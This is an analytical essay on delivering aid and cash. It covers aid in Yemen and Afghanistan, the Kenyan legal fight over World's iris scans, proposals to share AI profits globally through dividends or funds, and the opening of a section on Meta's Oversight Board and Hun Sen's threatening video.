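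The effect of stopping aid therefore depends largely on what the rulers would do next. If they would feed people themselves, withdrawal does little harm and denies them a subsidy, but otherwise it mostly hurts the hungry. The Houthis' record suggests that they would let people go hungry. In Saada, 15 UN and other aid organisations worked in 14 districts in July 2024, and a year later two worked in three districts. Since roughly late 2022, the typical level of hunger there has worsened from crisis to emergency on the international scale. Fighting, American cuts and the terrorist designation also contributed, but nothing suggests that the Houthis replaced the lost aid.

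The case for suspending aid is stronger than the case for ending it permanently, because rulers can still win suspended aid back. SIGAR's report cites a 2019 suspension in Yemen as a success. It produced a signed agreement within six weeks, but four years later the WFP and the Houthis still could not agree on who should receive food. The threat of losing aid also works only on rulers who want it. The Houthis wanted it enough to sign in 2019, but since 2024 they have accepted its loss across the north rather than release the aid workers they are holding.

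The evidence favours continuing aid to Afghanistan, at least as phone payments to very poor people, even if the Taliban collect some tax on what they buy. Donors would do better to publish that cost than to claim it is zero. In northern Yemen, the WFP could not responsibly ask its local employees to keep working while the authorities were arresting them, and this would be true even if all the food had reached the right families. The UN says it will keep talking to the Houthis to free its staff and resume aid. It has little choice, although the talks also give the Houthis a reason to keep holding the detainees.

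## World in Kenya, where a company paid people for iris scans

In Yemen the World Food Programme wanted biometric records so that nobody could collect two rations. The World project, called Worldcoin until 2024, similarly scans irises to establish that each person on its network is a real human who has signed up only once. In 2023 it gave people in Kenya its own digital currency in return for a scan, and large crowds queued until the government shut the project down.

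### What World offered

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World in 2019 with Alex Blania, who runs it. A person downloads an app and visits an Orb, a device that scans her face and eyes. The company's software turns her iris pattern into a code and compares it with existing codes. If the code is new, she receives a World ID, which lets her prove online that she is human. In countries where the company thinks the law allows it, she also gets tokens of a cryptocurrency called WLD.

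Kenyans got 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50) in the summer of 2023, though the value depended on the market. At 180 shillings a token, a price that a Kenyan judge cited the following January, the 25 tokens would have been worth 4,500 shillings.

In *Introducing Worldcoin*, the letter that launched the project on 24 July, Blania and Altman (2023) described a currency "received simply for being human". They hoped it would "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody), but they did not promise such an income or say who would pay for it. *Worldcoin*, a guide on the cryptocurrency blog Finxter, quotes the project's white paper as saying that a basic income "requires a separate funding source", such as a share of an AI lab's profits.

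World's tokens alone could not have provided a universal basic income. Finxter gives the planned supply as 10 billion tokens over 15 years. Fortune (2023) reported that 75 percent would go to what the company called its community, 13.5 percent to investors and 9.8 percent to the initial development team, with the rest in reserve. At 25 tokens a person, the community's 7.5 billion would cover 300 million people. Shared among everyone alive, they come to less than one token each. World was therefore offering a one-off reward and a system that might later distribute money from another source. Later proposals for a global AI dividend suggest where that money could come from.

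### Who ran the scheme

World left Kenya's government out of all four functions. The project issued the tokens itself, and their cash value came from whoever bought them on an exchange. Anyone an Orb could scan was eligible, so nobody had to judge who was poor. The scheme still left some people out. Grace, the hypothetical widow with a basic phone and a small farm, could not have run the app, and the company worked from 30 locations in Nairobi. The tokens went to a wallet inside the app. The groups that later sued said the privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya.

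Four foreign companies were behind the project: Tools for Humanity's US and German companies, the Worldcoin Foundation in the Cayman Islands, and World Assets Limited in the British Virgin Islands. In December, Fortune (2023) described the foundation as the project's nonprofit steward, while Tools for Humanity, a for-profit business with hundreds of millions of dollars in venture funding and Altman as chair, still did the development work. The founders called the network "owned by everyone", but Kenyans who had sold their tokens had no obvious way to influence any of the four companies.

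The companies hired Kenyan marketing firms, which sent agents working on commission to sign people up in shopping malls and at public events.

### Two years of warnings

The company began scanning Kenyans on 31 May 2021, during a test phase. Kenya's data regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, learned of the scanning in 2022, when BuzzFeed approached it for a story, according to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024).

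On 23 June 2022 the regulator told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis, "whichever is later". Justice Kanyi Kimondo quoted that wording in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024). The company said it had stopped the scans, but it kept its app running and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers emailed the regulator to say it would go ahead with processing.

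The 60 days had run out by then, which partly supported the company's position. But the restriction remained in force under the "whichever is later" wording because the regulator had still not accepted the company's lawful basis. The regulator then weakened its own position by registering the German company as a data controller, an organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The certificate was dated 15 September, the day after that email. The regulator registered the American company in April 2023, and six weeks later told both companies to stop collecting data.

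The dispute was partly about the law. The company relied on several legal grounds at once, including contract, legitimate interest and consent. The regulator replied that Kenyan rules allow only one ground for each use of data, whatever European guidance might permit.

After the global launch in July 2023, crowds formed at a Nairobi conference centre. On 2 August the interior ministry suspended the project. The same day the minister for information technology, Eliud Owalo, said on television that Worldcoin was "acting within the law", a remark he later denied making, according to Nation's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin*. Blania told members of parliament that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by then.

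Those numbers contrast with Homa Bay, where many people turned down GiveDirectly's much larger sum because they suspected it wanted something in return. World said openly that it wanted iris scans, which may have made its offer easier to believe. Nairobi is also very different from rural Homa Bay, and we can't infer anything about the people who stayed at home from a crowd at a conference centre.

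The regulator went to court within a week, and on 14 August a judge barred the company from collecting more data or processing what it already had. In September the regulator cancelled both certificates. At the end of that month, a parliamentary committee reported that the companies had broken Kenya's data protection, consumer and cybercrime laws, and that neither Tools for Humanity company was on Kenya's business register.

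The committee also found fault with every government agency concerned, as noted by Walubengo, a Kenyan lecturer in information technology. He pointed out that the criticism of the regulator rested on a common mistake, since the regulator issues certificates for handling data and does not license companies to trade.

### The case that five groups brought

In August 2023 five Kenyan groups asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a body acted lawfully. They were the Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

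The companies first argued that the court should not hear the case. If the judge had accepted any of the arguments below, foreign firms would have become much harder to sue in Kenya.

| What the companies argued | What Aburili decided |
|---|---|
| The groups had given no data of their own and should have gone to the regulator first | Only people whose data are at stake can complain to the regulator, and the constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest |
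| Nobody had served the court papers on the foreign companies properly | Their Kenyan lawyers had taken part for months without objecting |
| Judicial review applies only to public bodies | Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private companies too |

The companies' use of local agents and lawyers mattered to the second decision. A scheme run entirely online, with no local representatives, would be harder to bring before a Kenyan judge.

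The groups' first substantive complaint concerned the impact assessment, in which an organisation works out the risks to people before it handles their sensitive data. The companies said they had submitted one in June 2022, a year after they began scanning Kenyans, and updated it in September 2023, after the government had shut them down. Neither version therefore did what the law intends. Aburili did not go through the document. She largely adopted the regulator's account and wrote that the evidence clearly showed a failure to conduct the assessment. She worded her order more carefully, so that it covers an inadequate assessment as well as a missing one.

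She gave much more space to consent. Kenyan law requires it to be express, free, specific and informed. According to the regulator, one signature on the company's form covered comparing people's codes, training AI models on iris images and training staff. Government investigators also found that some Worldcoin staff had installed the app for people and accepted the terms on their behalf. Either practice would probably have invalidated the consent even if nobody had received tokens.

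But Aburili went further and held that the tokens themselves spoiled the consent. She reasoned that people might feel they had to agree to get the reward, especially if they were poor and knew little about their rights, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". The data regulator had made the same point in 2023, saying the payment "borders on inducement", as reported in JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

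This is the weakest part of her reasoning as a general rule. Most people take jobs for the money, and nobody concludes that this voids their agreement. Her argument is stronger for iris scans, because a person cannot change her eyes the way she can quit a job, and because few people in the queue could have known what a company might do with the scan in ten years. At one point Aburili wrote that incentives could compromise consent if companies used them "without adequate transparency", which suggests that a well-explained payment might be lawful. Her order makes no such exception and forbids collecting data with consent "obtained through inducement of a cryptocurrency".

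If a payment of 7,000 shillings voids consent, a food ration offered to a hungry family must void it too. Aid agencies that scan irises would then need another legal ground that Kenyan law recognises, such as protecting a person's vital interests.

The companies denied buying anything, saying that people took part voluntarily and with full information, and that no ordinary money had changed hands for data. Platinum De Plus, one of the marketing firms, said users could withdraw consent and delete their data. The project promised the regulator in a letter that it would never sell the data, and Kimondo, who was otherwise critical, wrote in 2024 that he had no reason to doubt this promise.

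The last main issue was data transfers abroad. Kenyan law requires an organisation to have safeguards in place before it sends sensitive data out of the country. According to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023), the regulator had already found the transfers unlawful because the consent was invalid, and had found that the companies had not obtained its confirmation of any safeguards. Aburili saw no evidence to the contrary.

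The company had told the regulator that the foundation kept the iris codes in the United States and the face and iris images in Italy or South Africa, depending on connection speed at sign-up. Kimondo concluded that the data were beyond the regulator's reach by the time it cancelled the certificates. The state could confiscate an Orb in Nairobi, but it needed the company's cooperation to erase data stored abroad.

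### From an order to preserve to an order to delete

The courts gave the company opposite orders about the data. In January 2024 Kimondo ordered it to preserve everything, because he doubted that everyone scanned had given informed consent and thought it risky that a foundation not registered in Kenya held the data abroad. In May 2025 Aburili gave the company seven days to destroy the biometric data under the regulator's supervision. She also quashed the decision to collect the data, and barred the companies from collecting more without a proper impact assessment or with consent induced by tokens.

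The regulator confirmed the deletion in a public notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. The notice followed what Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) called a comprehensive compliance audit. The company may have complied much sooner than the notice suggests, since Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026) reported that the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, had discussed the deletion with members of parliament in May 2025. TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023* reported that the regulator did not disclose how many people's data had been deleted.

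Kenyans have to take the regulator's word for it. In 2024 Kimondo accused the same office of "laxity" and called its late cancellation of the certificates a "poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence" with which it had issued them. If the company trained AI models on the images, deleting them would not remove what the models had learned.

The five groups still achieved more than most of the public bodies involved. By Mureithi's count, the regulator told the company to stop once in 2022 and twice in 2023 before getting a court order. Parliament's report made 11 recommendations, according to Sharp Daily. In April 2024 Mureithi asked the committee's chairman what had become of the report, but he had received no answer when he published. Prosecutors closed the criminal investigation without further action in 2024. The interior ministry did stop the scans but had no way of getting the data back.

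The groups could not have won alone. The regulator supported their case in court and supplied most of the evidence against the company. They also relied on a constitution that allows public-interest suits and a data law that Kenya had passed in 2019. Aburili rejected their request that she make the government write rules on the commercial use of personal data, because the regulator had shown that it was working on them. The people who had been scanned got their data deleted but received no compensation, which the groups had not requested.

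### Sovereignty backlash or ordinary law enforcement

Some of Kenya's response looks like sovereignty backlash. The committee called the project's activities "acts of espionage and a threat to statehood", partly because Worldcoin aimed to decentralise money, and wanted the state to block the project's websites, according to Digital Policy Alert. The espionage charge is hard to credit, because the evidence that Nation described showed a company sending data abroad without permission, which is illegal but is not spying. Walubengo thought the project was going well in Kenya "until it got too successful", when the queues caught the attention of the interior ministry, which began to ask whether World threatened national security.

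In the legal case, by contrast, Aburili applied a law that binds Kenyan organisations as well as foreign ones, and the regulator had objected to the company's use of data a year before the queues formed. The Katiba Institute had used the same law against Kenya's own government in 2021, which suggests the legal standard was not invented to keep foreigners out. In that case, a court found that the state had rolled out a national digital identity card without an impact assessment.

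The shutdown was therefore at least partly backlash, while the judgment enforced the law. Uganda's government stopped GiveDirectly in 2020 without a hearing, and the charity returned by negotiating with the president. In Kenya, World's companies presented their defence to a judge, who answered it in writing. Her order lets them return if they meet its conditions.

The company can fairly complain that the regulator registered it twice while objecting to what it was doing. Blania told members of parliament that its commitment to Kenyans was "genuine" and that it had tried to operate honestly. But it chose to keep processing data while the objections stood, and it was more cautious in the United States, where the founders' letter called the rules "less clear" and the company gave out no tokens in 2023. Kenya had no law on cryptocurrency either, and Walubengo reports that the committee could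 not decide whether the token offer was legal. The most likely reason for the difference is that the company had more to fear from American regulators.

According to Basic Income Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto UBI project*, Blania had told Reuters that nobody could shut World IDs down, because blockchains can store them outside the control of "any single entity". That may be true of existing World IDs, but the company needs an Orb and a physical site to issue new ones, and Kenya's interior ministry confiscated the Orbs.

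### World outside Kenya

By April 2024 the authorities in Spain, Portugal, Argentina, France and Britain were also scrutinising the project, according to Mureithi. Spain's data protection agency had ordered a temporary halt to the scans that March. In January 2025 Brazil's data authority barred the company from giving people cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans. The company began offering tokens to Americans that May.

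Lists of countries that have approved World may be misleading, because data regulators generally don't license a business before it opens. In Kenya, the ministry shut the company down while it held two valid registration certificates.

By October 2026 World was offering banks its proof that a user is human, along with tools to verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Banks answer to financial regulators and can take their business elsewhere, so they should be able to demand more of the company than the people who queued in Nairobi could.

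## Proposals to pay people everywhere a share of AI profits

World built a network that might one day distribute an AI-funded basic income, but it had no source of money for one. Others have proposed ways for a share of AI companies' profits to reach individuals in every country. These proposals are still sketches, with much more detail about raising the money than about paying it out.

### Computing power, access or money

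Arrangements to spread the gains of AI across countries are called AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts them by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

The resources are computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models, and they would mostly go to governments, universities and developers. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a short summary of the report, compare one version to CERN, the physics laboratory that many states run together. Governments that want control over AI prefer this option because a country that can build its own systems depends less on foreign companies. It is also risky because the same chips and methods could help somebody build a dangerous system.

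Access to finished systems can go to individuals, firms or public services. Companies could charge less in poor countries or let people download models for free. At early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its developer interface cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and Dennis and colleagues think the market might spread access without much help. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. Grace, the hypothetical widow in Malawi with a basic phone, would gain little directly from a cheaper subscription.

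Money can go to states or to individuals. Rich countries could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, a global fund could make grants to governments, or companies could pay people directly. Recipients can spend the money on AI or anything else, and Grace could collect hers from the same shopkeeper as before. Dennis and colleagues name GiveDirectly as the kind of organisation that could deliver the payments.

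### The Windfall Clause

The idea of a binding promise to share AI profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). An AI company would sign a contract with a body called the distributor. If the company's yearly profits ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output, it would owe the distributor a substantial share of them. One percent of world output is now more than $1 trillion, so a company could sign the clause and never pay anything significant.

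American directors must act in their company's interest, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars sounds like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that obligation is worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 percent chance of owing it has an expected cost of $649 million. That is expensive but not absurd compared with the roughly $414 million, in the same 2010 dollars, that the largest corporate donor of cash gave in 2015.

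Directors find the promise harder to justify by this reasoning as the windfall becomes nearer and more likely. If the profits were ten years away instead of 41, the expected cost under the same method would be about $17 billion, even if the chance of earning them stayed at 1 percent.

Companies have shown little interest in such commitments. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required anything similar. It capped investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but by 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

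O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute the money and sketched three options. In one, experts would make grants to whatever improved human welfare most. In another, specialist teams would use AI to pursue the UN's development goals. Only the third, the Windfall Trust, would treat people as owners. All living people, or perhaps all adults, would be its equal beneficiaries. Its trustees would have a legal duty to act for them, which the beneficiaries could enforce.

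Under this design, Grace would have the same right as a billionaire to challenge the trustees, though she would probably have to do it in a foreign court. O'Keefe and colleagues say everybody should have some voice in how the money is spent, and suggest that people might elect some of the decision-makers. They also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending, to persuade them to sign. These aims conflict, because a company that helps direct the money has more say than the people who are supposed to own it. OpenAI helped fund the report.

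O'Keefe and colleagues would protect the trust from governments by basing it in a country unlikely to seize it, or by setting up several trusts and cutting off any that a government captured. This guards against the government of the country that holds the money, but it would not stop a beneficiary's own government from blocking payments, as Uganda's did with GiveDirectly's. They also don't say who would deliver the money to the beneficiaries.

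### A dividend for every person

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova thinks that the clause is no longer enough, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and so never reach the threshold. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organisation with the same name as the 2020 sketch. She proposes a global dividend of regular payments to individuals in every country, which could start in the poorest communities and expand as the money grew.

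She considers several sources of money. A public fund could take shares in AI companies and their suppliers, which are harder to hide than profits, but it would have to act early and guess correctly which companies will grow rich. AI providers could require large customers who replace their workers to pay into a global fund as a condition of access, though the arrangement would collapse if one provider refused to go along. Governments could tax gains from AI and pass on part of the revenue.

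She argues that everyone has a claim on what AI systems earn because companies built them on public data and centuries of human knowledge. She wants to turn this moral claim into a legal entitlement, which she accepts lawyers would have to invent. She also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get the copyright exemptions they want and the public gets an income. But only governments can grant those exemptions, and the governments that matter most are those of countries where AI companies do business, so Malawi has little to offer in the bargain.

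Yelizarova does not settle who would govern the fund or make the payments. She warns of what happened in Russia, which gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and the wealth ended up with a few oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to public education and a steadier economy. A global dividend would need a rule on whether people may sell their claims, and a ban would stop the poorest from selling theirs to raise money in an emergency.

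Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* describes a Global AI Commons Fund with six possible sources of revenue:

- a levy of 10 to 15 percent on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion
- a tax on AI chips and data centres
- a fee for training models on public or scraped material
- a contribution from companies that replace workers with AI
- shares in AI companies
- a windfall tax on the AI profits of large technology firms

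The fund would pay out part of its money and invest the rest in retraining, communities and public services. Equal Right compares the training data to oil under land where a community has always lived, and admits that no law yet gives the community the equivalent of mineral rights.

Almost all of the six are taxes or would need a law to impose them, so the fund would depend on governments, above all those of the United States and China. Equal Right does not say who would run the fund. The fund would pay citizens at "state, national or even global level", so it could be called global but pay only the people of the countries that collect the tax.

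The argument from shared knowledge also gives some people a stronger claim than others. If claims depended on contributions to the training data, Grace, who has never posted anything online, would have a weaker claim than a prolific blogger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, avoid this problem by using five arguments, including human rights and the bad luck of being born in a poor country. They conclude that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it.

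That conclusion supports sharing in general more than it supports a dividend in particular. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the means of distribution to later research, and think that giving people technology sometimes works better than sending money, especially official aid. They also separate the right to benefit from the right to a say in how the technology is governed. A fund could therefore meet their standard without being accountable to any of the people who received its money.

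### Governments that already pay dividends

Yelizarova's main precedents come from the United States. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a self-governing tribe, pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and holds children's shares in trust until they are adults. Equal Right adds the Marshall Islands, which recently passed a law creating a national basic income paid from a sovereign wealth fund.

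In all of these schemes, a government pays its own members. Alaska's legislature can cut the dividend in a budget crisis because residents have no ownership rights in the fund, but residents can then vote the legislators out. The Cherokee members have a stronger legal claim, under tribal law, and their community governs the scheme. A global fund would have no electorate. It could copy the accounting of these funds fairly easily, but it would be much harder to reproduce the relation between payer and recipient that makes them accountable.

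The proposals with the most political support are national for the same reason. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the firms that use their products. The government would manage the fund, AI companies would contribute some of the money, and American citizens would receive the returns (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the paper deals mostly with the United States but calls for solutions that "must ultimately be global". OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects to develop them.

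Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half the stock of larger AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a sovereign wealth fund. A board of seven, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Sanders estimated a first dividend of about $1,000 a person, which comes to $340 billion a year for some 340 million Americans. The bill would let Congress spend only 5 percent of the stock's value each year, so the fund's stock would have to be worth almost $7 trillion to cover that. The cash would come from company dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI firms do not make a profit.

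The same $340 billion would come to about $42 each if divided among everyone on Earth. American voters would have to give up more than nine-tenths of the dividend, and rich countries' record on foreign aid suggests those voters would refuse. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income.

Wilkins objects in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* that such a fund ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The risk would be worse for a global fund, because a Malawian family has less to fall back on when the payment shrinks. Shareholders also have an interest in high AI profits. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* when OpenAI reportedly discussed giving Washington part of the company, since the government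 would be regulating a firm it partly owned.

### How the designs divide the four functions

| Design | Funding | Choosing recipients | Delivery | Hearing complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust sketch, 2020 | AI companies, under contract | Everyone alive, or all adults | Not settled | Suits against trustees |
| Yelizarova's global dividend | Shares, company payments or taxes | Everyone, perhaps poorest first | Not settled | Not settled |
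| Global AI Commons Fund | Mostly taxes | Every eligible citizen | Not settled | Not settled |
| National funds (OpenAI, Sanders) | AI companies | National government | National government | The country's own courts and voters |

The global designs all fund payments without going through the recipient's government, as GiveDirectly does in Kenya, but they still depend on the governments of the countries where AI companies are based. Those governments could tax the companies first, forbid the transfers or take the shares. A change of policy in Washington could stop the money for everybody at once, much as the American aid cuts of 2025 stopped it for many programmes.

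Universal eligibility is the best feature of these designs. Nobody has to judge who is poor, so the fund avoids the secret tests that puzzled villagers in Homa Bay and the phone-based scores that nobody could explain in Togo. If the fund starts with the poorest, someone has to make that judgment again, unless it pays everyone in poor districts, as GiveDirectly does in its chosen Malawian villages.

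A universal fund also has to verify that each person exists and has enrolled only once. GiveDirectly uses state ID cards for this in Malawi. World tried to use iris scans in Kenya, but a court ordered it to destroy them. A fund that bypassed governments would therefore still need either their registers or its own biometric database, which many governments would resist.

Delivery would also depend on phone companies and banks that governments license. The proposals give the least attention to handling complaints. A right to sue trustees might deter them from stealing from the fund, but it would not help a recipient whose payment went to somebody else's SIM card.

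### A hypothetical fund of $50 billion a year

A hypothetical global fund might pay $50 billion a year to 800 million people, roughly the tenth of humanity that lives on less than $3 a day. No organisation has proposed exactly this.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payment to each person | $62.50 a year |
| Size compared with GiveDirectly's deliveries in 2022 | About 350 times |
| Loss at a rate of 1 percent | $500 million |
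| Money blocked if one country with 20 million recipients refuses entry | $1.25 billion |
| Complaints, if 5.9 percent of recipients make one | About 47 million |

The payment is about 17 cents a day, and a year of payments is close to the total that a rural recipient of Togo's Novissi received. If the fund gave every living person an equal share, as the Windfall Trust sketch would, each would get about $6. Funding even this modest scheme would require $1 trillion in shares under Sanders's 5 percent rule, or between $330 billion and $500 billion of AI revenue above the threshold under Equal Right's levy.

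Delivery costs would seriously constrain the fund. GiveDirectly has reported that 88 cents of each donated dollar reached recipients in its standard campaigns. At that rate the fund would have to raise about $57 billion, which would leave about $8.50 for enrolling, paying and answering each person. GiveDirectly's payments are often around $1,000, so the same percentage gives it more than $130 a person for delivery. The trial of phone payments to Afghan women spent about $12 per woman on delivery. A fund could cut costs by enrolling people once and paying them for years, but it could not afford repeated home visits.

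GiveDirectly lost about 1 percent worldwide in 2022, when staff stole from families in Congo. The same rate of loss in this fund would be more than three times everything GiveDirectly delivered that year, and would equal the whole annual payment of 8 million people. Donors could well accept 1 percent as a good result, but those 8 million people would need a way to report the loss and get their money. If 5.9 percent of all recipients complained, the rate in GiveDirectly's Kenyan surveys, and one operator handled 5,000 cases a year, the fund would need more than 9,000 hotline operators, working in hundreds of languages.

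It is harder to decide what the fund should do when a country refuses it entry. If the fund shared the blocked $1.25 billion a year among everyone else, each person would gain about $1.60, and the people whose rulers kept the fund out would lose their claim. If it held the money for them, the total would reach $6.25 billion after five years. That would respect their claim, but it would also give their rulers a growing sum to bargain over, and people who died in the meantime would get nothing.

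Governments have a reason to let the money in. A government with 20 million recipients would gain $125 million a year if it collected a tenth of what they received through sales tax and other charges.

### Paying citizens and letting governments tax them

Some supporters of cash aid think this tax is the best thing about it. *Just give all the money to the poor?* (Ulrich, Nystrand and Buur, 2022) makes the case for official aid, without reference to AI. It starts from the estimate that annual aid before the pandemic, about $180 billion, would have given each of the world's roughly 120 million poorest households $1,500 a year, less the cost of delivery.

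If donors moved aid from ministries to citizens, governments would lose revenue and have to replace it by taxing their citizens. Value-added tax would replace some of it automatically, since recipients spend most of the cash and the tax already brings in about a quarter of central government revenue in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments would need better registers and more competent tax officials, and those improvements could spread to other departments. Taxpayers would then demand something in return. Ghana's government, for example, raised value-added tax in 2000 and 2003 and earmarked the increases for particular public services.

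Ulrich and colleagues are careful about where this would work. Following earlier research on taxation, they list three conditions:

- The government must badly need the revenue, with no easy loans or state company profits to use instead.
- Taxpayers must be able to resist, for example by avoiding the tax or protesting.
- Some forum must exist where the two sides can bargain.

Elsewhere a government may simply extract more from people, as some have in the past. Ulrich and colleagues think a better bargain is less likely in Zimbabwe and Congo than in Ghana, Kenya or Uganda.

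An AI dividend would probably fail the first condition, because the argument depends on taking money away from governments, and a dividend would add new money without changing their budgets. Governments could tax the dividend, but nothing would force them to, and some might use it as an excuse to cut their own welfare payments. Yelizarova expects AI to shrink the income tax that governments collect from workers, which would create the pressure that Ulrich and colleagues require. But a state that depended on taxing the dividend would in effect depend on the fund, and would have more reason to please the fund's managers than its own taxpayers.

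The evidence from earlier cash schemes is not encouraging either. GiveDirectly's grants in Siaya added almost nothing to village or county revenue, though a regular dividend might raise more. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda also cast doubt on the belief that paying taxes is what makes citizens keep watch on their government.

Who collects the taxes also matters. SIGAR, the American watchdog, counted the taxes that the Taliban collected from aid organisations as a cost of working in Afghanistan. Under the tax-back argument, collecting such taxes is part of how the scheme is meant to work, but taxpayers are also meant to push back, and Afghans have little means of doing so.

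### Whether states should receive the money instead

Many people who want AI's gains shared do not want outsiders to pay individuals. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) want the states of what they call the Global Majority, roughly the global South, to organise, claim the benefits and put them to use. They worry that "sharing" may repeat older patterns of dependency, in which poor countries receive what rich ones choose to give. In global health, for example, countries have provided genetic resources for research but usually not received the resulting products. Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that the United States and China will treat AI benefits as another way to win allies.

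The argument that governments can bargain better than individuals is a good one. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, and its government could make demands that the company would have to take seriously. Individuals receiving $62.50 a year have no such influence, and a fund's managers could cut the payment without losing anything they needed. Some benefits, such as computing power and trained engineers, also cannot sensibly go to individuals.

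The usual argument for bypassing governments is that some would keep the money. Dennis and colleagues say that sending it through local governments may raise concerns about transparency and political interference. They give equal weight to the worry that outsiders would be deciding how to allocate resources in another country, which becomes more serious as the sums grow.

Some evidence supports the reply. Togo's auditors found that Covid cash had gone to ineligible people, and the Houthis diverted food from families in their own territory. But outsiders also lose money, as GiveDirectly did in Congo, so theft alone does not settle the question. A government that spent AI money on power lines would not be stealing it. Ulrich and colleagues note that African elites have often resisted spending public money on cash transfers, and an elected government may sincerely prefer roads. In that case,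 the disagreement is about whether the money belongs to each person or to the country, and none of the proposals gives a convincing way to settle it.

The two camps overlap. Wiaterek and Yelizarova both co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution of money with technology transfer and limits on dangerous capabilities. States could negotiate the total, where they have leverage, and agree in the same treaty that part of it goes directly to individuals.

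That compromise would work where a government can speak for its people. Afghanistan and northern Yemen would still need a fund that could go around their rulers, and somebody would have to decide which other countries did too. O'Keefe and colleagues would let their scheme cut off trusts that a government had corrupted, but they do not say who would decide this. Whoever did would have power over whole countries, and the governments most likely to be bypassed would have the strongest reasons to refuse to sign.

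## AI oversight by bodies that states did not create

Some people want outside bodies to oversee AI companies as well as distribute their profits. Without a government, overseeing a company is harder than paying people. A charity needs recipients who want its money and a phone network to send it through. An overseer needs access to a company that may not want to grant it, and some power to make the company act on the findings. A factory inspector has both because the law lets her enter without permission and fine the owner. A body that no state created usually has to get both from the company it oversees.

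### Meta's Oversight Board and the Cambodian prime minister

Private oversight of AI companies is very new, but social media has an older example. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2020 so that outside experts could review its decisions about what people may post. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's recommendations for wider changes, but need not adopt them.

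On 9 January 2023 Hun Sen, Cambodia's prime minister since 1985, gave a speech at the opening of a road project. He told people who accused his party of stealing votes that they could choose between the legal system and "a bat", and he talked of sending gangsters to their houses. The speech was streamed live on his Facebook page, which had about 14 million followers, and the video drew about 600,000 views.

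The Oversight Board's published decision *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) describes how Meta handled complaints about a video. Three users reported the video, and Meta's software closed their reports without human review. When the users appealed, two reviewers found nothing wrong. Specialists at Meta then decided that the video broke the company's rule against threats of violence, but they left it up as newsworthy. One user appealed to the Board, and Meta also referred the case.

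On 29 June the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also made six recommendations, including that Meta suspend Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. CNN (2023) pointed out that a suspension would silence his page less than a month before a general election.

Hun Sen left Facebook before Meta could decide. His account went offline that night, and the Cambodian government's *Meta Spokesperson Says the Company Does Not Delete or Suspend* (2023) confirmed that he had removed it himself. The telecommunications ministry expelled Facebook's representatives from 30 June and ended the company's partnerships in Cambodia, but the government promised not to block the site because Cambodians wanted to use it.

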